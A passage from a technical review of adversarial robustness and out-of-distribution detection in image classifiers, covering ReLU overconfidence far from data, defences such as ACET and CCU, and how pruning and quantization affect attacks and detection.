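Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying random noise images by increasing values of α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 8.1 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 1.5 for a digit network and 28.1 for one trained on photographed house numbers (the SVHN dataset). But pixel values cannot exceed 1, so most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images.

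The researchers then clipped the scaled noise back to the legal range. On each of four datasets, the ordinary network still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. This is a real failure, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because clipping moves the input off the ray. At a scale of 8.1, clipping also sets about 88% of the values in uniform noise to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white image.

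The other difficulty is that the theorem describes what happens after an unlimited move, while an attack with a budget of 8/255 changes each pixel value only slightly. A network's confidence could approach 100% as an input moves toward infinity and still barely change across the whole range of real images. Explaining the attacks requires explaining why confidence changes so quickly over such short distances.

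### Many small slopes add up

Within one region, a change δ alters the logit gap by ⟨vₖ − vⱼ, δ⟩. An attacker with an l-infinity budget ε can choose the sign of every entry of δ, so the largest increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of vₖ − vⱼ. Take a two-class network with 3,072 inputs, and suppose changing any one input by its full range would move the gap by 0.05. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can add 4.8 to the gap, which raises the confidence from 50% to 99.2%. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move the gap by about 0.09.

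In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed why such slopes should be expected. Training usually starts from random weights with a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to a unit, so that signals neither fade nor explode from layer to layer. For a single unit connected to every pixel, the absolute slopes then add up to about d · 1/√d = √d. They proved that the same growth holds for a wide class of deep ReLU networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. A picture 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many values as one 32 pixels wide, so by this rule a network that takes the larger picture is about seven times as vulnerable.

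The proof covers only untrained networks, but in their experiments the dependence on image size persisted after training and weakened only under strong regularization. They also found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and they suggest that networks may revert to their initial behaviour away from the training set. If that happens on unseen photographs of the right classes, it is likely to happen on digits and noise too, though they did not test this.

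### Training leaves some directions untouched

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that the training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, as points on a sheet of paper do in a room. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs, which also lies in the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value.

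Suppose all the toy network's training points had x₂ = 0. This input would then have carried no information, and the weights that multiply it, −0.4 and 0.8, would never have changed during training. But they affect the output when x₂ is not zero. The network predicts class 1 at (1, 0) with confidence 0.843, and changing x₂ to 2 switches the prediction to class 2 with the same confidence.

For the full-sized case, Melamed and colleagues proved that the gradient pointing out of the subspace very probably has a length of at least

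√(kℓ / (2md))

where d is the number of inputs, ℓ the number of unused directions, m the number of hidden units and k the number that are on. With half the units on and nearly all directions unused, this is about 0.5 however large d is. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the problem.

The assumption that the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace is roughly true of small pictures. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variation. The theorem about gradients applies more widely than the second theorem, which proves that a small perturbation changes the network's answer. The second theorem requires so many directions in which the data do not vary that, for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, it covers only networks with at most about eight hidden units. Both theorems start from points in the data's subspace, so they illustrate a mechanism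 that could affect OOD inputs but do not prove that it does.

The mechanism fits the results of Sehwag and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network resisted most attacks that started from valid photographs but few that started from noise.

### How much of image space counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all legal images that a network assigns to a particular class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the confidence passed 90%, which is an OOD attack without a budget.

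They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Each λⱼ is the variance of the samples along one of their main directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variance is in one direction and equals the number of dimensions if the variance is the same in every direction. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples for each class had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class had a ratio of about 10. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with this many dimensions passes close to every possible image, so a small change is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those that better withstood attacks on valid pictures had lower-dimensional sets, down to about 250 dimensions, and the search had to move farther from noise to reach them.

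This is good evidence that confident inputs lie close to almost any noise picture, but the dimension and the distance are not independent measurements. Uniform noise already fills all 3,072 dimensions, so if the search moves each starting picture only slightly, the samples will fill nearly all of them too, whatever the true shape of the set of confident inputs. The high dimension may largely be another measure of the short distance, which would weaken the claim that one causes the other.

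### ACET: training on worst-case noise

Hein and colleagues proposed a defence for inputs within the image range. Their simpler version, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), makes half of each training batch noise and penalizes confidence on it. The noise consists of shuffled pixels from training pictures and uniformly random pixels, blurred so that it has some larger structure. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) replaces each noise picture z with the most confidently classified picture that PGD can find near it. It minimizes

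E_in [ −log pᵧ(x) ] + λ · E_noise [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of maxₖ log pₖ(z + δ) ]

with an l-infinity budget of 0.3 and λ = 1. The valid pictures x are not attacked in training. PGD takes 40 steps during training and 200 in the test. These are the average confidences of their CIFAR-10 networks:

| Pictures | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
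| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after attack | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

CEDA scored perfectly on ordinary noise but failed almost completely under attack. ACET fixed this without reducing accuracy, though it did not help with photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data.

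Even ACET's benefit on house numbers may not be reliable. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) retested ACET on CIFAR-10. Confidence on attacked noise was again at the 10% minimum, but on unaltered house numbers it averaged 82.2%, compared with 84.2% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, ACET hardly changed confidence on any of five OOD collections. These results suggest ACET mainly protects against the kind of input it trains on.

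Training ACET on photographs instead of noise helps. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained it on a large collection of small photographs from the web, then altered CIFAR-100 pictures by up to 0.01 per pixel value. ACET's AUROC was 74.5%, compared with 13.0% for an ordinary network. But its guaranteed AUROC was 0%, because their method could not prove any useful limit on its confidence.

ACET's effectiveness also depends on the distance measure used for the perturbation budget. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) trained a version of ACET on uniform noise with the original l-infinity budget, then attacked it from uniform noise using a different distance measure. The attack succeeded for 64.5% of the pictures on CIFAR-10 and 95.5% on house numbers.

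The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET. In the scaling test, ACET raised the median α for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, so high confidence still occurred, but farther away. For CIFAR-100, the median was 9.9 with or without ACET.

### CCU: a guarantee from density models

Meinke and Hein instead changed the architecture. Their method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), adds two density models, which estimate how common an input is among valid pictures and among OOD ones. Call these estimates q_in(x) and q_out(x). The probability of class k becomes

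p̂ₖ(x) = ( q_in(x) · pₖ(x) + λ · q_out(x) / K ) / ( q_in(x) + λ · q_out(x) )

where pₖ(x) is the ReLU network's own probability and λ is now the assumed ratio of OOD to valid inputs, set to 1 in the experiments. When q_in is much larger, CCU gives roughly the network's answer. When q_out is much larger, every class gets about 1/K. The order of the classes never changes, so the mixing itself costs no accuracy.

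Since pₖ(x) cannot exceed 1, the result satisfies

p̂ₖ(x) ≤ (1/K) · ( 1 + ((K − 1)/λ) · q_in(x)/q_out(x) )

It is therefore enough to show that q_in/q_out tends to zero far from the data. Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps every Gaussian in q_out at least twice as wide as the widest in q_in. A narrower Gaussian falls off faster, so the ratio goes to zero in every direction. Far from the data, the ReLU network's prediction then has almost no weight, however confident it is. Meinke and Hein derived an explicit distance beyond which no class's probability exceeds 1/K by more than a chosen margin.

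Adding CCU to the toy network lowers its confidence much more at a point far from the origin than at one nearby. In this example, q_in is a Gaussian of width 1 and q_out is a Gaussian of width 2, both centered at the origin, and λ = 1. At (1, 0), the ratio q_in/q_out is 2.75, and the confidence drops from 0.843 to 0.751. At (5, 0), the ratio is about 0.0003, and the confidence drops from 0.9998 to 0.5002.

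The same formula gives a certificate for a whole ball around an input. Within a ball of radius R, q_in is at most its value with every valid Gaussian's centre moved R closer, and q_out is at least its value with every OOD centre moved R farther away. Meinke and Hein used a distance that gives more weight to directions in which the training pictures vary little. For each of 200 noise pictures, they found the largest surrounding ball in which the CIFAR-10 CCU model's confidence provably stays at or below 11%. They then attacked other methods inside those balls, with 500 PGD steps and 50 restarts.

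An attack counted as successful if it raised the network's confidence above its median confidence on valid pictures. Attacks succeeded every time against an ordinary network, ODIN and outlier exposure, and never against CCU or the version of ACET trained on photographs. The comparison favours CCU, since the researchers chose the balls in which CCU had a guarantee. But even if CCU's confidence reached the proved limit in every ball, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against noise would still be 94.7%. CCU's test error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary network.

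Closer to the data, CCU offers little protection. When q_in is large, CCU returns the ReLU network's output almost unchanged, including its response to an attack. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, CCU's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell from 93.0% to 23.3% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.01, and its guaranteed AUROC was 0%.

CCU's guarantee was also 0% for uniform noise in those tests, because they measured distance differently from CCU. To cover every change of up to 0.01 per pixel value, CCU's ball has to contain a cube in 3,072 dimensions, whose corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as its faces. CCU's distance also stretches some directions far more than others, so the ball has to be even larger. The resulting limits on confidence were higher than the network's highest confidence on any valid test picture.

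Certificates for small per-pixel changes to photographs required a different method, which Bitterwolf and colleagues built from interval arithmetic. A later system, ProoD, added its own guarantee for inputs far from the data.

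## Pruned networks

Pruning cannot stop a ReLU network's confidence from growing far from the training data, but within the range of real images it could make an attack on an OOD input harder or easier. The toy network with two inputs and two classes shows both outcomes. Its first-layer weights are 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero, here −0.4 and 0.3. Before pruning, changing the input from (1, 0) to (1, 2) switched the prediction to class 2. After pruning, the prediction stays at class 1, with 59% confidence. At (−1, 1), however, pruning raises confidence from 62% to 69%, because the deleted weight of 0.3 had been lowering the second hidden unit's value.

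### Removing noise or removing capacity

The argument for pruning is that large networks pick up noisy patterns that occur in many kinds of picture, and that these patterns make OOD inputs resemble the training data. *Average of Pruning* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of scenes rose at first, then fell once it made almost no errors on its training pictures, even though test accuracy was still improving. Widening a network also kept raising its accuracy, while AUROC rose and then fell.

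They illustrate the argument with a linear classifier for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One feature, x₁, averages y for valid inputs and 0 for OOD inputs. Another d features are weak and cannot tell the two kinds of input apart. Each averages ηy for valid inputs, where η is small, and η times a random sign for OOD inputs. Every feature also has noise with standard deviation σ. The best classifier is the sign of

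f(x) = x₁ + η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1})

and the detector accepts an input if |f(x)| is above a threshold. For class +1, f averages 1 + dη². For OOD inputs with a positive sign it averages dη², so the difference is 1 however many weak features there are. But the standard deviation of f is σ√(1 + dη²), which grows with d. With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 50,000, the averages are 6 and 5 and the standard deviation is 2.4, so the two kinds of input overlap heavily. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which Cheng and colleagues use as a simple model of pruning, removes all the weak features once it is as large as η.

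The model supports pruning less than it first seems to. Cheng and colleagues measure the share of OOD inputs accepted at a fixed threshold, which rises with d partly because |f| also grows for valid inputs. AUROC, which uses no fixed threshold, is 63.5% with no weak features, 66.6% with 10,000 and 61.3% with 50,000. Removing all 50,000 would raise AUROC by about 2 points but increase the classification error from 0.7% to 15.9%.

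Cheng and colleagues tested pruning on real networks. They trained a network, removed the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and repeated the cycle. As sparsity (the share of weights removed) increased, AUROC fell less late in training and the fully trained network detected OOD images better.

The argument against pruning is that it removes capacity a robust classifier needs. Such a classifier must give the same answer throughout a small region around each picture, so its decision boundary has to bend around all of those regions. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial pruning* that, with fewer parameters, this boundary is harder to maintain than one that only has to separate the pictures. Keeping confidence low around every OOD input would presumably also be harder with fewer parameters.

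Another danger is that compressible networks can be easier to attack. The experiments in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) showed this even after adversarial training. The layers of these networks rely mostly on a few neurons or a few directions, which makes the rest easy to remove. Suppose a layer stretches its input by some factor in each of 100 perpendicular directions, and the squares of the factors add up to 100. If the factors are equal, each is 1. If only four are above zero and those are equal, each is 5, and a perturbation along one of those directions has five times the effect. The harm comes from training a network to be compressible, not from compressing it afterwards, since deleting the small factors from a finished layer leaves the largest one unchanged.

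### Eight pruning methods on one network

In *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* (2022), Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues tested pruned networks on both adversarial attacks and OOD detection. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used eight pruning methods, some applied before training, some during it and some afterwards. Among these, SNIP scores each weight w by |w · ∂L/∂w|, a rough estimate of how much the loss L would change if that weight were removed, and removes the lowest-scoring weights. IMP removes the smallest weights over several rounds of training. Edge-popup leaves the weights' values unchanged and learns which weights to keep.

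The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the whole budget in one gradient step. The OOD pictures were unaltered house numbers from SVHN and photographs from CIFAR-100, and the detector used the network's confidence.

Almost every pruning method increased accuracy under the l-infinity attack at 8/255, but pruning did not help against the l2 version. On both OOD collections, AUROC stayed close to that of the unpruned network, except with Edge-popup. This held only partly for a small network for digits, where detection of Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, dropped much more.

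A plausible reason for the difference between the two norms is that an l-infinity attacker's gain depends on the sum of the absolute slopes, while an l2 attacker's gain depends on the length of the slope vector. If a classifier has 10 slopes of 1 and 90 slopes of 0.1, the sum is 19 and the length is 3.3. Setting the 90 small slopes to zero cuts the sum to 10 but the length only to 3.2. Deleting a weight deep inside a network does not simply set a slope to zero, so the real effect could differ.

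The l2 attack may also have been too weak to reveal anything. The paper's appendix gives a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale without distinguishing between the norms. If 8 is the total length of the l2 change, that change is about 1/55 as long as an l-infinity change of 8 to every pixel value.

FGSM is a weak test because a network that withstands a one-step attack may still fail against one with a hundred steps. Ayle and colleagues also estimated each network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. The estimate was higher after pruning with every method except Edge-popup, which would suggest that those pruned networks are more vulnerable. But the estimates range from about 10¹¹ to 10²⁷, far too large to be of much use in predicting how these networks respond to small changes.

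### Sparsity or the training objective?

The paper's most striking result comes from a separate experiment. Ayle and colleagues froze the weights of a trained network and gave each weight a random score. At each step they used only the half of the weights with the highest scores, computed a loss and adjusted the scores to reduce it. They did this with three different losses. One penalized changes in the output when FGSM altered a photograph. Another rewarded equal class probabilities on OOD pictures. The last used photographs with added random noise. All three resulting networks have 50% of their weights:

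| Network | AUROC on SVHN | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 90.3% | 19.9% |
| Mask trained on attacked photographs | 77.6% | 72.9% |
| Mask trained on OOD pictures | 99.7% | 60.2% |
| Mask trained on noisy photographs | 78.0% | 64.4% |

The rise in AUROC from 90.3% to 99.7% can't be due to sparsity alone, since the other two masks are just as sparse and lowered it by more than 12 points. The loss that produced the rise is essentially outlier exposure, but it trains a mask instead of new weights. Chen and colleagues got a score almost as high using outlier exposure on an unpruned network. Ayle and colleagues did not train an unpruned network on the same OOD pictures, so their experiment can't show whether sparsity contributes anything. They also do not name the OOD pictures used in training. If the pictures came from SVHN, the test was much easier.

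The accuracies under FGSM are suspiciously high. The mask trained on OOD pictures classified 60.2% of attacked photographs correctly, even though its training included none. In tests by Piras and colleagues, the best unpruned ResNet18 had been adversarially trained and reached 49.5% at the same budget under AutoAttack, a much stronger attack. The two attacks are too different for a direct comparison, but a stronger attack would probably remove most of the mask's apparent gain.

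Pruning has a clearer benefit when the aim is to save resources. Averaging the outputs of five AlexNet networks raised the AUROC on SVHN from 83% to 89%. Five networks with 80% of their units removed also reached 89% and together needed less than half the memory of one full network.

### Networks that are sparse from the start

Lei, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Unknown Step by Step*, found that sparsity weakened OOD detection. They studied sparse training, which never builds the full network. It starts with most connections missing and, at regular intervals, drops some of the remaining ones and adds others. With two such methods, RigL and SET, the AUROC was lower than with ordinary training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are the results for SET on CIFAR-10, using the confidence score:

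| Sparsity | Test accuracy | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.0% | 64.0% | 66.4% |
| 90% | 93.9% | 64.7% | 67.5% |
| 95% | 92.6% | 67.6% | 68.0% |
| 99% | 87.6% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

Extra sparsity makes little difference up to 90%. Most of the deterioration happens between 95% and 99%, where the network also becomes a noticeably worse classifier.

Lei and colleagues suggest that missing connections block routes that training could otherwise take, leaving the network stuck in poor solutions. A network pruned from a full one had those routes available before pruning. This would explain why their results differ from those of Ayle and colleagues, but measuring a lower AUROC does not establish its cause.

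The training objective mattered here too. Lei and colleagues added an output for uncertainty, gave more weight to training pictures the network got wrong, and averaged the network's weights from the last part of training. With these changes, a RigL network at 95% sparsity had an average AUROC of 91.6% on far-OOD pictures, compared with 90.9% for an ordinary RigL network at 80% sparsity, which had four times as many weights.

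### DICE: masking the last layer

Sparsity can also be part of the detector. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, take a finished network and mask weights only in its last layer. Each unit feeding that layer contributes its value times a weight to the logit of each class. DICE (directed sparsification) averages every contribution over the training pictures, keeps the largest averages and sets the other weights to zero. It then computes a score from the masked logits:

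S(x) = log( exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)) )

The energy score tends to be higher for valid inputs. Accepted inputs go through the original last layer, so the mask does not affect their labels.

Sun and Li explain the benefit through variance. A valid picture of a class activates a small set of units strongly, while an OOD picture produces scattered activity across many units. Suppose the contributions of an OOD input to one logit are independent, with variances σ₁² to σ_m². Removing the first t of them lowers the variance of the logit by

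σ₁² + … + σ_t²

For example, suppose 100 units contribute to a logit. On a valid picture, 10 of them each add 1 to the correct logit and the other 90 add nothing, so the logit is 10. On OOD pictures, each of the 100 contributions varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the logit averages zero with a standard deviation of 5. The valid logit is then 2 standard deviations above the OOD average. Pruning the 90 units that add nothing on valid pictures reduces the OOD standard deviation to 1.6, which puts the valid logit 6.3 standard deviations above the OOD average.

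Independence is a strong assumption, but Sun and Li report that most of the measured covariances are close to zero, and they derive a version for correlated units. The larger gap in the argument is that removing any units lowers the variance. Dropping 90 units at random would shrink the OOD spread just as much, but it would also reduce the valid logit to about 1. The relevant measure is the spread relative to the distance between valid and OOD inputs. Sun and Li also measured that distance on CIFAR-100 and found that masking slightly increased it.

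The choice of weights makes a large difference in practice. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Sun and Li removed 70% of the last layer in several ways and used the energy score each time:

| What was removed | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| Weights with the lowest contributions (DICE) | 34.8% | 90.8% |
| Smallest weights | 52.8% | 87.1% |
| Random weights | 76.3% | 76.6% |
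| Units with the smallest weights | 90.8% | 49.2% |

Ordinary magnitude pruning improved detection slightly, while removing whole units reduced it to chance level. DICE's gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 fell from 26.6% to 20.8%. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations instead of removing weights, did slightly better than DICE on ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 31.4%. Combining the two methods lowered the FPR95 to 27.3%.

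Koda, Zolfit and colleagues (2023), in *Pros and Cons of Weight Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that weights useless for classification are often useful for OOD detection. This seems to conflict with DICE, which keeps the weights that contribute most to the class logits. But Koda and colleagues saw the largest gains from pruning with a different kind of detector, which measures how far an input's hidden-layer values lie from those of the training data. A weight could matter to such a detector while adding only noise to the logits. Pruning also helped most with OOD inputs very unlike the training data, so the same pruned network can look better or worse depending on the detector and the OOD collection.

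Sun and Li tested DICE only on unaltered pictures. Their variance argument does not extend to attacks, because it concerns how widely the logits of ordinary OOD pictures scatter, and an attacker searches for an extreme value. The mask also leaves the gradients through the remaining weights intact, so PGD can still increase the contributions that DICE keeps.

### Attacks that start from valid pictures

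Research on attacks against pruned networks has used valid images, and the results conflict. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews the evidence. Two studies of pruning without adversarial training found that it improved robustness, but both retrained the networks after pruning and neither reported results for PGD. An early unpublished study used PGD and found that neither the pruned nor the original networks withstood it. Two later papers have similar limits. *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective* (2024), for instance, reports that removing layers from a ResNet56 improved robustness at every pruning level, but its only gradient attack was FGSM. In reinforcement learning, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) reports that the controller of a simulated hopping robot became more robust as it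 was pruned, up to about 40%, beyond which its ordinary performance suffered.

*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), one of the two favourable studies, also warns against removing too many weights. In a digit network with 98% of its weights removed, a measure of resistance to l-infinity attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.38, while resistance to l2 attacks fell from 1.39 to 1.11. Ayle and colleagues found the same split between norms. In another network with 99% of its weights removed, both measures fell. Resistance could drop sharply before clean accuracy did, so testing on ordinary pictures would not have revealed the damage.

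Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, conclude that pruning leaves robustness about the same. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four kinds of network and tried seven attacks. A ResNet50 classified 7.8% of PGD-altered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly before pruning and between 7.1% and 8.3% after they removed the filters with the smallest l2 norm. But accuracy was already so low before pruning that it could not have fallen much further. They also computed every attack on the unpruned network and then showed the altered pictures to the pruned ones. The results therefore show that attacks transfer well, which matters because attackers can often download the original network, but the study did not test attacks designed for the pruned networks.

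The transfer fits an earlier finding in *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021). On test images with added random noise, pruned networks' predictions agreed with those of the original unpruned network more often than a separately trained network's did.

Liebenwein and colleagues also measured how much of a network they could remove before its error rose by more than half a percentage point. For a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, magnitude pruning could remove 85% of the weights when they tested on clean photographs, but only 67% on average when they tested on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. With enough random noise, the figure fell to zero. It barely changed for some networks, such as a wide residual network, where it fell from 98% to 96%. Liebenwein and colleagues call the corrupted photographs "out-of-distribution", but these still show classes the network was trained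 on, so the results do not measure OOD detection.

Liebenwein and colleagues' work complicates the capacity argument. When they included some corruptions in training, the pruned networks regained much of what they had lost, even on corruptions left out of training. The smaller networks therefore had enough capacity, but ordinary training had not used it well. The researchers suggest that having many parameters implicitly steers training towards more robust solutions, and that a pruned network needs explicit help. It is less clear whether training on corruptions would also help with adversarial inputs, and they suspect it would help less with changes very different from those in training.

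### Pruning with robustness as the goal

Adversarial pruning tries to provide that help by choosing the weights to remove, or retraining the remainder, with attacked pictures. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 such methods and retested the 11 with usable code, using AutoAttack at 8/255. Some methods begin with a full network that has already had adversarial training, which makes a before-and-after comparison possible. These are the accuracies under attack of four of them, for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with individual weights removed:

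| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |

All four lose robustness, but the amount depends heavily on the method. HARP, which learns a separate pruning rate for each layer, keeps over nine-tenths of its robust accuracy with only 1% of the weights. Its clean accuracy rises from 81.3% to 83.4% at 90% sparsity, so pruning would appear to improve the network by the usual measure. At 99% sparsity, even plain magnitude pruning had 37.0% accuracy under attack when rates varied by layer, compared with 30.0% when every layer lost the same share of weights.

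The capacity argument predicts this loss, but in the benchmark, moderate pruning did not always reduce robustness. On SVHN, HARP's accuracy under attack rose from 42.1% before pruning to 45.4% at 90% sparsity, then fell to 34.4% at 99%. This rise is weaker evidence because Piras and colleagues had trouble getting several methods to work on SVHN and base their main conclusions on CIFAR-10.

They also compared their results with those in the original papers, which relied on PGD. The published accuracies were 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points higher. This difference is larger than the gap between many competing methods and about as large as HARP's total loss of accuracy from pruning.

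### The untested combination

These experiments either attack valid pictures or show the network unaltered OOD pictures. No published study appears to have attacked OOD inputs on pruned networks. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a paper on pruned intrusion detectors, describes two other kinds of security research on compressed networks, one on backdoors that activate after compression and one on inputs that exploit differences between a full network and its compressed copy.

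Results from the two existing kinds of test cannot simply be combined. Sehwag and colleagues found that, for unpruned networks with adversarial training, robustness around valid pictures was a poor guide to robustness around OOD ones. They saw a similar pattern with feature squeezing, a defence that aims to detect altered pictures. Attacks from OOD pictures succeeded about as often as attacks from valid ones, but with a smaller l2 budget. Good detection of unaltered OOD pictures is no better a guide, since outlier exposure detects them very well but fails under a very small attack.

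A direct test could mostly use existing methods. Researchers could prune a network to several levels and run PGD from the same OOD pictures against each version, using that version's own gradients. They would also need an unpruned control with the same training loss and the same amount of retraining, to separate the effect of removing weights from the effect of further training. A gradient-free attack would check for gradient masking. The test should include networks trained on attacked outliers, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network already has an AUROC close to zero under attack, so pruning could hardly lower it.

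## Quantized networks

Quantization often rounds a network's activations as well as its weights, and an attacker's change to the input reaches the logits through the activations. Rounding can erase this change or magnify it. Suppose a network rounds its activations to the nearest whole number. If an attack moves a value from 3.1 to 3.3, both round to 3 and the change disappears. If it moves a value from 3.4 to 3.6, they round to 3 and 4, so a change of 0.2 becomes 1. If three more layers each double their input, the two values become 24 and 32, a difference of 8. Without rounding, they would be 27.2 and 28.8, a difference of only 1.6.

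### Error amplification

Rounding the pixels of a picture to fewer colour levels is a known defence, because it removes many small changes. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that rounding the activations inside a network had the opposite effect. They rounded the activations of a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 to between one and five bits, then attacked it with FGSM, the one-step attack, at 8/255. The last column gives the accuracy of networks trained with their remedy:

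| Activation bits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (unrounded) | 94.8% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 51.3% |

At five bits, the ordinary network lost 0.1 points of clean accuracy but 9.1 points under attack.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues took 128 photographs and measured how far an attack moved the activations after the first convolutional layer, relative to the size of the clean activations. Rounding to three bits reduced this distance for attack strengths up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger ones. They argue that each layer amplifies the change, so even a small one eventually becomes large enough for rounding to increase it. In a second network, VGG-16, the relative distance grew from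 layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits.

Whether rounding absorbs small changes depends on where the activations lie. If they were spread evenly between the levels, a change of a fifth of a step would cross a rounding point one time in five, and each crossing would become a full step. The average change would stay the same, but the l2 length of the layer's total change would more than double, because a few large jumps add more to it than many small shifts. Rounding would reduce this length only if most activations lay well away from the rounding points, as values close to zero do. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on valid photographs. OOD pictures produce different activations, so the threshold of 3/255 may not hold for them.

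Their remedy limits how much each layer can stretch a change. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network f is at most the product of the constants of its layers φ₁ to φ_L:

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) · Lip(φ₂) · … · Lip(φ_L)

A constant of 1.2 per layer allows a change to grow by a factor of about 165 over 28 layers, while a constant of 1 allows no growth. If the constant is below 1, rounding can remove a change that passed through an earlier layer. For instance, if the layers in the whole-number example multiplied by 0.3 instead of 2, the values 3 and 4 would become 0.9 and 1.2, which would both round to 1.

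For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the constant in the l2 norm is the largest singular value of W, which takes too long to compute at every training step. Lin and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss instead:

(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over all the weight matrices, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when every singular value of these matrices is 1, so that no layer stretches its input.

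With β = 0.001, accuracy under attack was about 50% at every bit width. Most of this improvement came from the penalty, which raised the unrounded network's accuracy from 39.3% to 49.1%. Rounding added at most 2.7 points. The improvement also depends on FGSM being a weak attack. With one-bit activations and a stronger penalty, the network classified 53% of pictures correctly under FGSM but only 4% under PGD at the same budget, compared with 1% for an ordinary network under PGD. When Lin and colleagues computed the PGD pictures on a separate network, the defended network got 50% right and the ordinary one 64%, which contradicts their conclusion that the method consistently improves resistance to transferred attacks. The method did help when combined with adversarial training, raising accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%.

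*A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) applies the idea of amplification to weight-rounding errors. If rounding changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the paper measures the resulting error as the largest length of ΔW·z over all inputs z of length 1. This number depends only on the weights, so it bounds the error on both OOD and valid pictures.

### Why gradient attacks fail on step functions

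Rounded activations can also make a network hard to attack without making it robust, an effect called gradient masking. For example, a unit might output 1 if 0.6x₁ − 0.5x₂ is at least zero and −1 otherwise. At (0.5, 0.7) the sum is −0.05, so the output is −1. Tiny changes in the input don't change the output, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising x₁ by 0.05 and lowering x₂ by 0.05 brings the sum to 0.005 and changes the output to 1, so an adversarial input exists even though the gradient doesn't lead PGD to it.

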